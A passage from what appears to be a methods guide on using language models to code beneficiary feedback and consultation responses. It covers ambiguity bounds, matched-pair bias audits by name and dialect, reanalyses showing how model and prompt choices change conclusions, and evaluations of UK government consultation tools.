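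Some texts will remain ambiguous under any codebook. For these, Nakamura and colleagues calculate bounds, which show how far a total could move depending on how the ambiguous texts are coded. The lower bound assumes that the code applies to none of them and the upper bound that it applies to all:

lower bound = share of all texts that are clear and have the code

upper bound = lower bound + share of all texts that are ambiguous

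If 22 of 100 comments clearly complain about a clinic's staff and 10 more could be read either way, the share of complaints is between 22 and 32 percent.

Staff can estimate the share of ambiguous comments by judging a random sample and using disagreement between models as a proxy for ambiguity in the rest. Suppose the models disagree on 8 percent of all comments. In a random sample of 200, staff find 24 ambiguous comments (12 percent), while the models disagree on only 15 (7.5 percent). The models' figure is 4.5 percentage points too low in the sample, and adding this to the 8 percent gives a corrected share of 12.5 percent. This is the difference estimator again, applied to ambiguity instead of to the code itself. When in doubt, staff should mark a comment as ambiguous, because missing ambiguous comments makes the bounds too narrow.

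Bounds are much less informative for comparisons. If complaints make up 22 to 32 percent of group A's comments and 17 to 27 percent of group B's, group A's share could be anywhere from 15 points higher than group B's to 5 points lower. The researchers had the same problem when they reanalysed 4,525 passages on climate change from United Nations speeches to see which countries presented it as a security threat. They judged 24 of 200 sampled passages ambiguous, and coding the ambiguous passages differently, but still defensibly, could reverse the direction of an estimated effect. Two regressions, one on the models' labels and one corrected with human codes, had given much more precise estimates.

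A manager can still learn something from such wide bounds. Their extremes would occur only if coders resolved every ambiguous comment one way for group A and the other way for group B. That is unlikely, but differential error is a milder version of the same pattern, so the bounds show how much it could distort the comparison.

### Whose reading should count

Most of the 14 studies used texts by politicians, officials, journalists or campaigners, but two used texts closer to beneficiary feedback. One used answers to a survey question about how climate policy might harm the respondent, and the three human coders agreed fairly well on which answers concerned taxes or costs (alpha 0.75). The other used translated speeches from village assemblies in Tamil Nadu, in southern India, where residents raise problems with local officials. The coders agreed much less on whether a speech concerned the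 allocation of funds (alpha 0.38).

Nakamura and colleagues list one of these speeches as ambiguous. The speaker says that the council approved a benefit for 13 people, that only two have received it, and that nobody has acted for six months. The complaint is clear, and is ambiguous only under a code designed for a study of who sets the agenda in village meetings. A welfare agency with a code for unpaid benefits could code it easily. Low agreement on programme users' speech can therefore mean that the codebook does not fit what people are saying, which is easier to fix than vague speech.

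The argument that some texts have no single correct code is also weaker for feedback than for old speeches. A person who contacts a complaint line meant something, and staff can often ask what it was. Two outsiders and a model may all label a remark ambiguous because it uses an unfamiliar local expression that any neighbour of the speaker would understand.

A model can be marked wrong under human coding rules for keeping a respondent's explicit choice. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Code “Other/Specify” Responses in Surveys*, Yan, Sepulvado and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o code write-in answers to a question about race from 100 members of an American survey panel. Senior staff judged 89 to 100 percent of its codes correct, depending on the write-in box. One person had written "Mayan" in the box for American Indian tribes, and the model moved the answer to "other race", which staff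 counted as a mistake. Another had written "Taiwanese American" under "Other Asian", and the model left it there. Staff counted that as a mistake too, because their rules reclassify Taiwanese respondents as Chinese, although the form gave Taiwanese as an example of "Other Asian".

Coders' backgrounds also matter, especially for judgements such as whether a remark is offensive. Mehrotra and colleagues found that men rated a set of Reddit comments as slightly more offensive than women did, and that ratings differed even more by age. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to answer as a member of an age group, its 90 percent confidence intervals contained that group's real average rating only 13 percent of the time, so a model playing that role is a poor substitute for readers from the community.

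The right standard depends on the decision. If a programme wants to know what people need or what went wrong, it should settle disputes by what the speaker meant, and coders who know the community are better judges of that than researchers or models. If it is checking whether a case meets a legal definition, it has to apply its own rules, even when the speaker would describe the case differently.

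### The objection that interpretation is not classification

Some researchers reject the idea of checking codes against a standard. In reflexive thematic analysis, associated with the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, a researcher reads the material repeatedly and develops themes from it, drawing on their own experience and position. Glessmer (2026), an academic who blogs about research methods, quotes Braun and Clarke as denying that coding "can ever be accurate", because they hold that meaning is not fixed in the data. Braun and Clarke consider it incoherent to combine this approach with codebooks or with coders who must reach agreement.

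In 2025, 419 qualitative researchers from 32 countries signed *We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research*, a statement by Jowsey, Braun and colleagues. They hold that reflexive qualitative analysis is a human practice because it requires a subjective, positioned and reflexive researcher. Glessmer lists their three reasons for rejecting generative AI: it cannot make meaning, qualitative research needs to be done by humans, and the technology harms the environment and the workers who filter toxic content.

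Some of these reasons apply more widely than others. The claim about meaning concerns reflexive analysis, which a charity isn't doing when it counts complaints about late payments. The claim about harm would apply to those counts as much as to an academic's interviews.

The objection about meaning still matters for feedback, because someone has to decide what the codes should be. Suppose several women say that at the clinic they "wait until the others have gone in". If the codebook has a code for waiting times, staff and the model will both apply it and agree perfectly. A researcher who knew the village might realise that the women were giving way to families of higher status, so hiring another nurse would not help them. Accuracy tests would not find this problem, because the human coders used the same codebook as the model.

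Several researchers have replied to the statement. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, argue that complete rejection misunderstands how researchers currently use these tools and would isolate qualitative research from wider developments. Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer, in *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, object that generative AI is not a single method. They point out that it includes many open models that scholars can configure, and think some of these models suit qualitative work because they take account of context. *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, an opinion article in Times Higher Education, warns that refusing the tools affects whose experiences institutions hear about, including in international development.

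Greenhalgh's reply, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, is the most useful for an organisation. Greenhalgh shares the concerns about meaning and bias but does not think they justify a total ban, and asks instead who has authority over the interpretation. Greenhalgh also separates AI-led analysis from human-led analysis. Hudde and Taflinger's procedure is human-led, because the models only applied a codebook that the researchers had developed.

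This division of labour does not satisfy the strictest version of the objection, because Braun and Clarke do not accept that a finished codebook can capture meaning. It does keep people responsible for the step that accuracy tests cannot check, but they have to read a lot of answers to do it. Hudde and Taflinger expect that a task like theirs would need at least a few hundred hand-coded answers before the codebook is stable, and that a model saves relatively little work below about 1,000 answers. A charity with 300 comments can have its staff read them all.

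## Experiments that change only who seems to be speaking

A model can follow a clear codebook and still code the same complaint differently depending on who seems to be making it. The Rohingya interviews showed that errors can vary with real speakers' characteristics, but real groups also differ in what they talk about, how long they speak and how their words are translated. Matched-pair experiments isolate the effect of identity by changing only the clues to who is speaking.

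### How a matched pair works

A researcher can take a comment such as "The office sent me away twice and I still have no ration card," sign one copy with a name common in the majority group and another with a name common in a minority, and have the model code both. Over many pairs, chance differences average out and the effect of the name remains. Linguists have used the same idea since 1960 to study how people judge speakers by their language.

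These experiments don't require anyone to decide which code is right, because both copies of a comment should get the same one. If the comments are a random sample of those an organisation receives, the average difference between the copies in how often the model applies a code estimates the false gap that the name alone would create between two groups saying the same things. A difference of zero suggests only that the name doesn't change how often the model applies the code. The model could still make other errors that differ between groups.

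### Names and dialect

Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam applied this design to 19 models in the audit *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, collecting over four million yes-or-no judgements between January and March 2026. In the name test, Törnberg put 200 first names associated in the United States with Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic or white people into 211 short introductions. One reads "Hi, I'm [name]. I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." The models answered 39 questions about the person, such as whether the person was aggressive, poor or worth hiring.

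Most of the gaps were a few points or less. On average, the models called people with Black names self-disciplined 6 points less often than people with white names, and aggressive 1.2 points more often. The largest average gap, 7.6 points, favoured people with Arab names on hiring. Only 116 of the 2,964 combinations of model, question and group showed a significant gap after correction for the number of tests, although the gaps often went in the same direction across models. Törnberg left anything relevant to the questions out of the introductions, so the models had little besides the name to go on. A name probably matters less in a complaint that describes what happened, but the audit did not test this.

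Dialect mattered far more. Törnberg wrote 15 introductions and 20 messages expressing confrontation or frustration, each with the same content in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English, a variety with its own consistent grammar. The table gives the difference in how often the models answered yes. The fall of 0.77 for professional tone means they judged the tone professional 77 percentage points less often when the text was in African American Vernacular English.

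| Judgement | Dialect minus standard, in points | Models with a gap in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Worth hiring | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Angry | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Credible message | −14 | 14 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9 | 18 of 19 |

The two largest gaps are the least surprising, since a reader asked about professional tone may react to informal grammar. The gaps on hiring and credibility are harder to defend, because the facts were identical. No people judged the same texts, so the audit can't show whether the models were more biased than human coders would have been.

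On hiring, every model favoured Black names over white ones, by 3 points on average, and every model marked down the dialect. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models against the kind of bias that is easiest to spot. An organisation that tested a model only by swapping names could therefore approve one that penalises people for how they write.

The dialect results rest on only 35 constructed pairs, and the anger and toxicity figures on 20 of them. All the cues are American, so we can infer little from the size of the gaps about, for example, caste names in India or a refugee dialect of Arabic. The models judged tone and character but not needs. The newest models tested were from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and their developers have since released several more.

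Real dialect may produce bigger effects than constructed dialect, according to earlier work cited in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026). The paper used a model to translate 17,479 real tweets in the dialect into standard English and back, then kept the tweets that a model gave the same sentiment label before and after the round trip. Even among these, the standard English version got a different label in 13 to 48 percent of cases, depending on which of six open models labelled it. The two models with the highest figures also often changed their label between the two dialect versions, so part of their result is general instability. The measure counts changes in either direction, so it doesn't show whether dialect makes a comment look more negative.

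### Complaints in 36 styles

Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, used texts much closer to programme feedback, namely complaints about banks that American consumers had sent to a public regulator. Two language models, instructed to keep every fact, rewrote each complaint in 36 styles meant to suggest writers of different ages, education levels, social classes and types of neighbourhood. Three AI systems then decided whether the bank should do nothing, fix something or pay.

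In 1,000 complaints held back for the final test, those written in styles suggesting older, college-educated or better-off writers got slightly more generous decisions, but the gaps in the share awarded money were at most half a percentage point. The facts of the complaint mattered far more. One system, GPT-4o-mini, awarded money 91.5 percentage points more often when an edited complaint described a documented bank error than when it described the customer's own mistake.

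Individual decisions were less stable than the averages. When Priest compared the same complaint written in two styles, one version got money and the other did not in 2.6 to 6.3 percent of cases, depending on the system. These changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out in the group averages, but a person could still be denied money because of how they worded their complaint.

The gaps may be small because the question was about a remedy, which, unlike a judgement of tone, depends on what happened. The texts may also be a reason, since models imitating a style produce a tidy version of how people write. Priest did not vary dialect, race, gender or whether English was the writer's first language, so the study does not contradict Törnberg's.

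### Which feedback codes are exposed

Codes that record a comment's tone are most at risk. A sentiment code could overstate one group's dissatisfaction, and a code for hostile or abusive messages could cause more of that group's complaints to be handled last. The evidence for both comes from American tweets and invented messages, but the gaps in anger and toxicity were in the same direction in nearly every model.

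The evidence on credibility is weaker because the models Törnberg tested rated introductions rather than complaints, and five of the 19 did not rate the dialect as less credible. The result is still a reason to have a person read any complaint that a model flags as doubtful.

The nearest parallel to judging urgency in feedback is hospital triage, where staff rank patients by how soon they need care. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) cites an experiment on more than 150,000 emergency admissions in Bordeaux, in which identical cases received a lower severity score about 2.1 percent more often when the record presented the patient as a woman. In other triage experiments, changing the patient's gender changed the urgency score in 9.9 to 43.8 percent of cases. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that range and notes that researchers rarely compare such figures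 with how often answers change when the input stays the same.

The share of changed answers also doesn't show the direction of the changes. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), adding that a patient had stable housing changed one model's urgency score in 18.8 percent of cases, and adding that the patient was homeless changed it in 18.2 percent. Stable housing nearly always lowered the score, while homelessness mostly raised it.

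None of these experiments tested codes for needs, such as food, water or late payments. These codes depend on what a person says, and the small gaps in Priest's study suggest that who seems to be speaking affects them less. This inference would fail wherever a model misunderstands a local expression for the need itself.

### Summaries written before coding

Some organisations have a model summarise long case notes before anyone codes them, and bias at that stage can remove the evidence for a code. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025), a London School of Economics study, tested for gender bias in such summaries using real records of 617 older people from a London local authority. Rickman made a copy of each record with the person's gender swapped. Two open models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, and two older models summarised both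 versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women. Gemma used physical health words about 5 percent more often for men, and mental health words 8 percent more often. It described a man as "unable" to do something 373 times and a woman 276 times, and 18 of its 19 uses of "disabled" were about men. One man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's version mentioned only "subsequent health complications". A coder using the woman's version could not have coded any of the three illnesses.

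Gemma mostly left out details about women rather than inventing details about men. In about 1.6 million checks for medical terms across the four models, Rickman found only 18 terms that were not in the original record. The study did not follow care decisions, so any effect of the bias on services is a plausible risk, not a finding. Lepone (2025), in the trade outlet LocalGov, reports that more than half of England's local authorities use language models in social work. Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women’s health care* reports Google's reply that Gemma was already in its third generation. The results therefore describe a model that councils may no longer use.

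Rickman also checked the tools meant to measure the bias. One of three ready-made sentiment classifiers scored the original records significantly differently when only the gender differed, so Rickman dropped it. An organisation that uses such a classifier to track satisfaction would have the same problem.

### Labels that a model avoids or overuses

A model may also avoid a label because the label is unpleasant. Survey researchers call the human version social desirability bias, in which people give the answer that sounds acceptable. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, looked for it in three small open models, Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen, which labelled tweets that people had already coded. The audit did not vary the speaker, so it measures errors that could affect any group's comments.

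The models erred in opposite directions. Zephyr missed 73 percent of offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3 percent of the others. Mistral wrongly labelled 60 percent of the non-hateful tweets as hate speech, and Qwen 53 percent. Zephyr's total for hate speech was correct, at 43 percent of 500 tweets, only because it missed 68 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 68 others. On abortion, 67.5 percent of tweets were opposed, but the three models found only 28 to 44 percent and labelled too many tweets neutral. A charity could miss strong criticism of its services in the same way.

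Changing the prompt did not reliably help. Telling Mistral to care about safety and fairness lowered the share of tweets it labeled as opposed from 44 to 37 percent, but asking it to reason first raised the share to 54 percent. Kotte can't say whether training for politeness and safety caused any of these errors, because the three models differ in many other ways. All three are much smaller than the leading commercial models, which may behave differently.

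### What a small accuracy check misses

Suppose staff check 100 comments, 20 of them from speakers of a minority dialect, and the model wrongly codes comments as hostile at a rate 9 percentage points higher for the dialect speakers than for the others. That would add about two errors. Accuracy on that code might be 90 percent instead of 92, and staff would be unlikely to suspect that dialect was the reason. A 2-point difference caused by names would add less than one error.

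Human reference codes may contain the same bias. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, in which people were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its probable dialect. If staff overreact to a dialect as the model does, they will not recognise its codes as errors, however many comments they check.

A matched pair needs no reference codes, and because it compares two versions of the same comment, differences between comments don't blur the result. Staff can test their own coding the same way, as long as no coder sees both versions of a comment.

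### Running the test on an organisation's own comments

An organisation can start with about 200 real comments chosen at random. For a rare code, such as disclosures of abuse, staff should add comments already known to fit that code and count them separately.

The changes should use cues that matter locally, such as names that signal religion or ethnicity, the speaker's gender, or the way people write in a particular district. Swapping a name takes seconds, but a dialect version needs a speaker of the dialect to write it and a second speaker to confirm that the meaning is the same. Language models can draft these versions but sometimes alter the facts. When two models checked a sample of Priest's rewrites, one flagged a change that could affect the decision in 3.3 percent of them and the other in 11.7 percent. Staff should also leave out comments in which the swap changes the situation. Rickman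 excluded records that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific conditions such as a mastectomy, so the test does not cover those cases.

The test also needs controls:

- The model codes the unchanged comments a second time, to measure its random variation.
- Someone rewords the comments without changing the apparent speaker, to measure the effect of wording alone.
- In a few comments, someone changes a fact that should change the code, to confirm that the model responds to content.

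If the cue is an added sentence such as "I'm an immigrant", a harmless added sentence makes a better control. *CompAIssionate Other* (2026) used "student" and "teacher" as controls.

The model should code every version separately, with the prompt already in use. Staff then count how many comments gain each code and how many lose it. An invented result for the hostility code might look like this:

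| Change to the 200 comments | Gained the code | Lost the code | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (second run) | 2 | 3 | −0.5 points |
| Reworded, same speaker | 9 | 8 | +0.5 points |
| Rewritten in dialect | 20 | 4 | +8 points |

The dialect version changed 24 codes, or 12 percent, but rewording alone changed 8.5 percent. Bias against the dialect shows up in the net change, which is 8 points. Its margin of error, calculated as for the difference estimator with gains as +1 and losses as −1, is about 4.7 points, so the net change is unlikely to be chance. Staff should choose a few codes to test in advance, because a test of 30 codes would probably produce one or two false alarms.

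If the test finds a gap, using a different model may remove it, as Llama 3 would have done for gender in the care records. That is less likely to work for dialect, because nearly all of Törnberg's models leaned the same way. Another option is to rewrite every comment in one plain style before coding, but this needs its own test. When Priest tried it, GPT-4o-mini's gaps by education and class shrank by about 90 percent, but two of another system's gaps reversed. The rewriting also made complaints less emotional, which could hide distress from the staff who most need to notice it, so they should keep and read the original text.

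## Reanalyses: how often coding choices change a conclusion

Each combination of model and prompt has its own pattern of errors, which depends on dialect among other things. Two careful analysts can therefore code the same comments with different models or prompts and reach different conclusions. To measure how often this happens, researchers have models recode texts that people have already coded, then repeat the same comparisons with the new codes.

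In 2025 Baumann, Hovy and colleagues published a large test of this kind, *Large Language Model Hacking*. They drew 37 coding tasks from 21 human-coded datasets, mostly of tweets, news articles, party manifestos and online posts. Eighteen models, from very small ones to OpenAI's GPT-4o, coded the texts with at least five prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

Each of their 2,361 hypotheses compared two groups of texts on one code. For example, they asked whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran the same significance test on the human codes and on each model's codes, and counted the model's conclusion as wrong if the two tests disagreed.

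### Four kinds of wrong conclusion

Suppose a charity asks whether women complain about late payments more often than men. A model's codes could mislead the charity in four ways. The table gives the rates for GPT-4o, which did best overall, and Llama 3.2 1B, which did worst.

| Error | What happens in the example | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False finding (Type I) | The model's codes show a significant gap, the human codes do not | 26% | 26% |
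| Missed finding (Type II) | The human codes show a significant gap, the model's do not | 32% | 59% |
| Wrong sign (Type S) | Both show a significant gap, in opposite directions | 4% | 16% |
| Wrong size (Type M) | Both show the same group complaining more, but by different amounts | off by 41% on average | off by 77% on average |

The false-finding rate covers only hypotheses where the human codes showed no significant gap, and the next two rates cover only those where the human codes showed one. The researchers' overall error rate weights the two sets equally. For GPT-4o it is (26 + 32 + 4) ÷ 2, or 31 percent. For the smallest models it is about 50 percent, hardly better than the 53 percent the researchers got by assigning labels at random.

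The 31 percent does not include errors in the size of a gap. Of the gaps that GPT-4o correctly identified, only 2.7 percent were within 10 percent of the size found with the human codes.

### Which comparisons fail

When the human codes gave a p-value just above 0.05, the usual cut-off for significance, the models produced a false finding close to 70 percent of the time. A charity has no p-value from human codes, but errors were also most common when the p-value from the model's codes was near 0.05, so such a result is a warning sign. Even a very low p-value did not guarantee a correct result.

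More accurate models led to fewer wrong conclusions, but high accuracy did not always prevent them. In one task, models coded whether essays that 11-year-olds wrote in 1969 about their imagined lives at 25 mentioned being a housewife. Some combinations of model and prompt reached an F1 score of 0.93 on this task and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

Baumann and colleagues also used a regression to see what predicted a wrong conclusion. The prompt's features accounted for well under 1 percent of the variation the regression explained. The coding task accounted for 21 percent, and whether the human codes showed a significant gap accounted for 57 percent.

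The prompt's wording can still matter. The regression included only two features of the prompt, its level of detail and whether it gave worked examples. It also held accuracy constant, although a better prompt helps mainly by making the model more accurate. In the same experiment, a model's best and worst prompts differed by more than 10 points of F1 on average. Making a prompt longer therefore does little to prevent a wrong conclusion, but a small rewording can still change the answer.

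### Choosing a result

The researchers then asked how easily someone could get a wrong conclusion on purpose. Among hypotheses with no significant gap in the human codes, 94 percent had at least one combination of model and prompt that produced a significant gap. Where the human codes did show a gap, 98 percent of hypotheses had a combination that hid it and 68 percent had one that reversed it. With only the seven best models, these figures fell to 70, 68 and 20 percent. Nearly every hypothesis also had a combination that gave the right answer, so a reader who sees only one result cannot tell whether it is right.

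Suppose a charity has promised a funder that its course will make people more confident, and wants to show that participants express confidence more often than non-participants. With seven good models and five prompts, it can try 35 combinations, any of which would look respectable in a report. A gap in the charity's favour is harder to find than a gap in either direction, but the best models could still produce a false gap in a given direction for about 40 percent of the hypotheses where no real gap exists.

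The same thing can happen without any intent to deceive. Staff run the coding, see no gap, and suspect that the prompt missed less explicit expressions of confidence. They revise it, run it again, and stop when the gap appears. If each attempt had GPT-4o's 26 percent chance of a false finding, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one false finding in three attempts would be about 60 percent. Similar prompts share many errors, so the true chance would be lower, but still above 26 percent. Staff can avoid this by choosing the prompt that agrees best with a hand-coded sample before they look at the comparison.

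A funder should ask how many models and prompts the charity tried, and what results each one gave. Agreement between two models is weak evidence if the charity could choose which two to report. For 61 percent of the hypotheses without a real gap, at least two of the best models produced a false finding with the same prompt.

Baumann and colleagues recommend preregistration, which means recording the models, prompts and tests before the analysis. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes running the registered analysis on the first eligible model released after registration, which the analyst cannot have tried. This prevents analysts from choosing a model because it gives the result they want, but an honest run can still be wrong, so the charity would need to check the model's codes against human codes.

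Another suggestion is a multiverse analysis, which reports the results from every reasonable combination of choices. Dallas Card, who reviewed the study in the blog post *Language Model Hacking*, doubts that anyone can list all the reasonable combinations and notes that running them could be expensive. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) applied the method to a 2025 study by Birkenmaier and Lechner, and most of the estimated effects pointed in the same direction as in the original. With stratified sampling, however, most estimates were no longer clearly on one side of zero. The choice of algorithm also explained part of the variation.

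### A trial of 21 remedies

Baumann and colleagues also tested ways of preventing wrong conclusions, all of which require people to code between 25 and 1,000 of the texts. The remedies differ in three choices:

- **Texts to code:** a random sample, the texts the model was least confident about, or those where a second program expected the model to be wrong.
- **Use of the human codes:** on their own, as replacements for the model's labels on the same texts, or in a statistical correction such as design-based supervised learning.
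- **Model:** one picked at random, always GPT-4o, or whichever agreed best with the human codes.

There are only 3 remedies that use human codes alone, because they require no model, and 18 that combine human codes with a model's labels.

Replacing some of the model's labels with human codes helped little, and false findings stayed between 30 and 38 percent. Using 100 human codes without the model lowered them to about 10 percent. The correction methods also restored valid tests, and one held false findings to the intended 5 percent with only 100 human codes. But the correction methods missed real gaps more often than the uncorrected mixture of human and model labels did, by up to 60 percentage points.

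Small samples can miss real gaps however accurate the coding is. Suppose 30 percent of women and 20 percent of men complain about late payments, and staff code 50 comments from each group. The difference will be statistically significant only about one time in five. A charity that finds no significant gap in 100 comments coded by staff has learned very little about whether one exists.

With 1,000 human codes and no model, the overall rate of wrong conclusions was about 20 percent, which was lower on average than the rate for any remedy that used a model. The method of choosing texts hardly mattered. Picking the model that agreed best with the human codes lowered the error rate by about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

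Card was surprised that the corrections did no better than human codes alone, since in theory they usually should, and wonders whether a few cases distorted the average. The trial's design may explain part of the result. The researchers split the tasks into 250 yes-or-no codes, many drawn from lists of 26 or more categories, so many codes were probably rare, and a plain correction adds noise when a code is rare. In some datasets, the human sample also made up as much as 70 percent of the texts, which left little for the model's codes to add. A charity with 20,000 comments, 300 of them coded by people, could benefit more from a correction.

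### Reanalyses of published findings

Eddie Yang, Yaosheng Xu and colleagues used 15 models to recode the texts from 14 political science papers, then repeated the papers' analyses with the new codes. *Yang, Wang, Zhou & Xu (2025)*, a set of notes on their work, reports an alpha of 0.12 to 0.41 between the models and the original codes, and 0.16 to 0.69 between pairs of models. Some of the original codes came from older software, so model errors don't account for all of the low agreement.

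In posts announcing the work, Yang (2025) reports that the models agreed more with the original codes on tasks where they agreed more with each other. A charity can therefore check cheaply for likely errors by running two or three models on the same comments and looking for disagreement, though this will miss errors that the models share. Card reports that Yang and colleagues also found that design-based supervised learning became worthwhile for most studies only with about 800 to 1,000 human codes.

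Yang and Wang reanalysed a study of Russian state television, changing only the language model. The original study had found that broadcasts were more likely to credit the country's officials for good economic news than to blame them for bad. Some models reproduced this finding, but others reversed it, which would have led readers to conclude that state television blamed officials for bad news.

Yang and Wang also reanalysed a trial of a literacy programme, and the results show that agreement with human coders is a poor guide to choosing a model. Of the eight models that scored the children's essays, GPT-oss-120b agreed best with the human raters (a correlation of 0.73) but gave only a modest estimate of the programme's effect. The estimate closest to the one from human scores came from Gemma 3 27B, which had a correlation of 0.65.

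Camuffo and colleagues found that changes in wording, context or model could shift the labels on business texts by 12 to 85 percentage points, even on simple tasks. They recommend using several prompts and models, with repeated runs, and combining the answers by a rule fixed in advance. McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on four political science tasks with the same hardware and found that interactions between model, prompt and method mattered more than any single choice. A prompt that works well with one model may therefore work badly with its replacement.

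Ludwig and colleagues show that coding choices can change the size, direction and significance of a result when an analyst has no hand-coded data. Hand-coded data would at least let the analyst estimate the error.

### Comparisons between groups

Small trained classifiers involve fewer choices than language models, but those choices matter too. Yeste and Rosso used a classifier on manifestos and news that gives each sentence a probability for each value, and a cut-off turns that probability into a yes or no. The classifier found 39 percent too few mentions of values with the default cut-off of 0.5, and 28 percent too many with the cut-off that gave the best F1 score. They then set a separate cut-off for each value, so that the classifier assigned that value as often as the experts had in another sample. This brought the total within 1 percent without changing the F1 score.

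Although the total was correct, the measured differences between the nine languages were still about 40 percent too small. Correcting every language with the same error rates made differences up to 3.9 times too large. When the researchers corrected each language using its own hand-coded documents, they recovered 86 percent of the significant differences, compared with 49 percent from simple counts.

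This result looks more encouraging than the trial of 21 remedies, but the correction used far more human coding, about 1,650 sentences per language on average. Yeste and Rosso report that about 20 documents per group were enough to improve on simple counts for the clearest differences. At 28 sentences per document, that is about 560 coded sentences per group. A different team coded each language, and the teams marked a value in 30 percent of French and English sentences but 86 percent of Hebrew ones. Some of the differences the method recovered may therefore reflect differences between the coding teams.

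### How far the 31 percent applies to feedback

Two datasets in Baumann and colleagues' study resemble beneficiary feedback more than tweets or manifestos do. One is a set of British voters' short answers about the most important issue facing the country, sorted into 48 categories. Coding by the larger models led to wrong conclusions for 21 to 24 percent of hypotheses about these answers, which is better than the average. The other is the set of children's essays, where GPT-4o's error rate ranged from 28 to 52 percent depending on the code. Most of the texts were in English, and none came from people describing a service they depend on.

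Some of the errors are only disagreements about whether a result falls above or below the 0.05 threshold. Card argues that this reveals more about the fragility of the threshold than about language models. The researchers' own check partly supports this. In 39 percent of GPT-4o's wrong conclusions, the estimated gap was not significantly different from the gap in the human codes. In the other 61 percent it was, so most of the errors were real differences in measurement.

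Card also questions the hypotheses, about half of which came from automatic splits of the texts, for instance by length or by whether they contained a certain word. The same features could influence the model's label. A comparison between two districts or between men and women may be less affected. Large, well-known differences, such as those between American Republicans and Democrats, should also be much harder to obscure with a good model and a sensible prompt.

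The error rates also depend on treating the human codes as correct. Some of those codes came from crowd workers, and Card thinks a strong model may sometimes be more reliable than crowd workers. The researchers removed texts on which the human coders disagreed, which makes the remaining codes more trustworthy but leaves out ambiguous texts like those a charity has to code.

Most importantly, the models are old. The newest version of GPT-4o in the study dates from August 2024, and the researchers limited each answer to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), too few for the model to reason first. Marston and colleagues found that reasoning improved some weaker models' coding of needs by more than 10 points. In Baumann and colleagues' study, stronger models also led to fewer wrong conclusions, though the gains were shrinking. Llama's error rate was 37 percent with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable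 numbers inside a model) and 32 percent with 70 billion.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the whole experiment with current models, so the error rate a charity would get from one is unknown. The prompts and code are public, and running the two commercial models in the original study cost about $520.

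## Evaluations of government tools on public consultations

British government departments have tested language models on comments they still had to act on, whereas the reanalyses above used texts that researchers had collected and coded years earlier. Before changing a policy, a department usually holds a public consultation, in which anyone can answer questions about the proposal. The UK government runs around 600 a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Officials or contractors used to read the free-text answers and count the themes by hand, which could take months.

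Two tools now do much of the analysis of responses to government consultations. The Incubator for AI, a team that builds software for the civil service, made Consult. The Department for Transport made the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) with the Alan Turing Institute, which researches data science and AI. Both teams evaluated their own tools and published detailed methods.

### How the two tools work

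Both tools draft a codebook from the responses, have officials approve it, and then apply it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Consult*, an official record from May 2025, describes a sequence of tasks for a language model, at that time GPT-4o:

1. The model adds background to each consultation question, so that the question makes sense on its own.
2. It marks each answer as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
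3. It draws themes from batches of answers, merges duplicates and rewrites the themes in neutral language.
4. Officials edit the list, adding, splitting, merging or deleting themes.
5. The model assigns the approved themes to every answer and gives its reasons. An answer can have several themes or none.

CAT follows a similar order, using Google's Gemini models, according to the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025). It draws themes from the answers several times, shuffling the answers each time, and then merges the results. It also lists "golden insights", rare points that could matter for policy. It assigns each theme by majority vote across several model runs.

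CAT's users must read a random sample of answers before they approve the themes, which takes one to five hours per 100 answers. A calculator suggests how many to read. For 5,000 answers with 15 themes, each raised in at least 5 percent of answers, it recommends 120, which gives about a 95 percent chance of seeing every theme at least once. A theme raised in only 1 percent of answers has a 30 percent chance of not appearing in that sample. Such a theme could still be important to a small group, for example one that supplies 5 percent of the answers and raises the theme in a fifth of them.

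### Consult's first evaluations

In an early test, two policy advisers and Consult each coded 600 answers from an old consultation, and their work was compared with that of a senior adviser, whose coding was treated as correct. Consult matched the senior adviser's themes 62 percent of the time, and the two advisers did so 70 to 73 percent of the time. The advisers matched each other only 62 percent of the time, and they skipped or misplaced labels on 29 of the 1,200 answers they coded. Consult took 3 minutes and the advisers took 6 hours.

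In later evaluations, reviewers saw each answer beside a list of themes, with Consult's choices already ticked, and changed any they disagreed with. The Incubator treated the reviewer's final choices as correct and calculated an F1 score for each answer. If Consult ticked themes A and B and the reviewer added C, the answer scored 0.8. The overall score was the average across answers, so rare themes hardly affected it.

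Consult's first live test was a Scottish Government consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 score of 0.76. Six reviewers left the themes unchanged for 60 percent of the answers and took a median of 23 seconds per answer. They added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times, so Consult missed themes more often than it assigned wrong ones.

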